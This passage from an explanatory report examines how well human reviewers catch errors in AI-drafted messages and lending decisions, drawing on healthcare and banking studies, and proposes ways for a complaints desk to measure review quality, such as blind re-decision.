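Use was lower in New York, where 75 clinicians used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Better prompts had raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that the drafts made responses 7% faster. But clinicians lose time when they read a draft and don't use it. According to TechTarget,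 the researchers estimate that reading drafts adds about 135% to the time spent on a message, though they couldn't tell how often clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. A complaints desk could avoid some of this waste by drafting a reply only after the triggers have run and the file is complete.

### Bankers, loan officers and their customers

Two field experiments in lending are closer to the bank's own work, and in both, researchers could check decisions against known outcomes. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. They trained an AI to predict which loans borrowers would fail to repay. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten old loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating.

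The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, so the bankers weren't simply copying it. But they were right three percentage points less often than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Because each loan had only two possible recommendations, the bankers must have corrected the AI's mistakes about as often as they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

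Yang and colleagues then gave advice to 130 of the bank's customers, who decided whether to invest real money. For four of the loans, the AI's advice and the bankers' advice were identical. Customers followed it 79.2% of the time when told that a banker had produced it with AI, and 68.3% of the time when told that it came from AI alone. In an online follow-up experiment, the banker's involvement seemed to increase emotional trust, but there was no evidence that people thought the advice was better.

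In this experiment, the extra trust made customers money because the advice was fairly good. The same trust could hurt someone who receives a bad decision. If the widow's rejection letter names the analyst who reviewed her complaint, she may be more likely to accept the decision and less likely to go to the ombudsman. Yang and colleagues didn't test rejection letters, but their result is a good reason not to advertise a human review that hardly took place.

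Loan officers in the other experiment did improve on their algorithm. Tian Lu of Arizona State University, interviewed in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, says the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which officers corrected a mistake. Decisions got worse when officers disagreed too often. The useful disagreements tended to come when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation, as they might if it recommended rejecting an applicant but highlighted a steady income and no missed payments. Showing officers the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed, but made them better at choosing when to disagree. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

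This seems to conflict with the FCA's experiment, in which more detailed explanations made consumers worse at spotting some errors. Lu's participants evaluated loans for a living, and the mistakes they caught left a visible contradiction. The draft rejecting the widow's complaint has no such contradiction.

### What reviewers say affects their decisions

For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of them from lenders. A bank's software typically gives a loan application a green, red or yellow light. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, and the case goes to a risk analyst who can decide largely independently. Züger and colleagues recommend this kind of escalation for other complex decisions.

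A yellow light works only if the software can detect its own uncertainty. One adviser described a couple living on a severance payment for the ten months until the husband's pension began. They had enough money, but the software recorded no income for him and would always reject them. The adviser could see that the couple's situation didn't fit the form. Other staff described processing such applications by hand, including one from parents on leave. A complaints desk similarly needs to let analysts process a letter by hand when they can see that the tool's categories don't fit it, even if no trigger has fired.

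The interviews also suggest why reviewers defer to software. Employees who fear serious consequences for one wrong decision may avoid overriding its recommendation. Bonuses matter too, because employees paid for lending volume will probably take more risks than those paid for accurate forecasts. Some staff called the software "AI" and overestimated it, although managers said it followed fixed rules.

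Human discretion can also hurt customers. One adviser described colleagues turning down a sound business because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted. The interviews can't show how often this happens or whether overrides improve lending overall, but they give a bank specific things to check, such as whether analysts have ever seen a colleague get into trouble for rejecting a draft.

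### What a firm can measure

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that analysts change or reject. Suppose the invented bank's rate is 2%. The table shows two desks that would both have that rate after 1,000 drafts, assuming every override is correct.

| | Excellent tool, attentive analysts | Weaker tool, inattentive analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 22 | 120 |
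| Wrong drafts that analysts change | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught | 91% | 17% |
| Wrong letters sent | 2 | 100 |

The override rate counts only the errors that analysts found, so it can't distinguish between these desks. Setting a higher target wouldn't help either. The German bankers departed from the AI's recommendation 30% of the time without improving accuracy.

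Blind re-decision, in which other analysts decide a random sample of cases again, can reveal the difference between the desks. A sample of 200 approved letters from each desk should contain about 20 wrong decisions at the second desk and probably none at the first.

If good analysts differ on 5% of cases even without AI, the re-decisions will differ from about ten of the first desk's letters and about 30 of the second's. That gap is still far too large to be due to chance. An experienced complaint handler can then read the disputed cases and decide which are real errors. At ten minutes each, the 200 re-decisions take about 33 hours, which the bank could spread over a month.

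The second analyst still has to search the bank's records herself, or the bank will wrongly count her agreement on a case like the widow's as evidence that the decision was right.

**Amount of editing** is a poor guide to whether analysts corrected anything important. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Many edits change only the layout. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians turning paragraphs into lists and moving text between sections, as well as correcting names and doses. At the bank, changing £430 to £340 takes fewer edits than rewriting the opening sentence to sound friendlier. The bank should therefore count changes to the outcome,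 the facts and the wording separately.

**Time per case** is most informative when it is very short. An analyst who approves a two-page letter in 40 seconds hasn't read it properly, but one who takes ten minutes may have been reading or doing something else. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded the 4% of messages where the clinician took more than ten minutes to start a reply, because long gaps probably meant interruptions. The bank could use the median for the same reason, and look separately at the fastest approvals. These may show a pattern like the one the ICO found among employers, whose managers only glanced at low-scoring candidates.

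**Later reversals** are cases in which the ombudsman, a court or the bank itself overturns a decision. They provide outside evidence of errors, but they arrive late and cover only customers who persist. If 5% of the 100 people who received wrong letters from the second desk went to the ombudsman and won, the bank would learn of five errors, perhaps months later. A fall in reversals could mean better decisions or more customers giving up. Each reversal is still worth tracing back to the original draft, because it may reveal a kind of error that analysts keep missing.

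### What financial firms report doing

The available survey figures on safeguards for vulnerable customers come from ArvatoConnect, which sells customer-service and AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the findings. It commissioned a survey of 1,000 senior decision-makers at UK banks, insurers and other financial firms. *Vulnerable People Trapped in ‘AI Doom loops’* reports that 29% of firms build in escalation to human support and 27% test their AI with vulnerable-customer scenarios. Financial Reporter adds that 31% test systems for biased or unethical outcomes before launch, and 26% formally assess the impact on vulnerable customers.

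82% of firms said they had already introduced AI designed to support vulnerable customers. If every firm answered both this question and the one about testing, at least 55% have such a tool but don't test with scenarios involving vulnerable customers. A third of the leaders didn't know who should be accountable for what AI does to these customers, while 92% thought their boards discussed vulnerability enough.

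ArvatoConnect benefits if firms believe they need help. The survey covers customer-facing AI in general, including chatbots, so the figures may not apply to drafting tools. They also depend on what each respondent counted as a test or an escalation route. Of the respondents, 32% said they didn't know how to test AI with vulnerable-customer scenarios before launch. A complaints desk could start by taking 50 old letters from customers who turned out to need a specialist, removing the names, running the letters through the tool, and counting how many it escalates.
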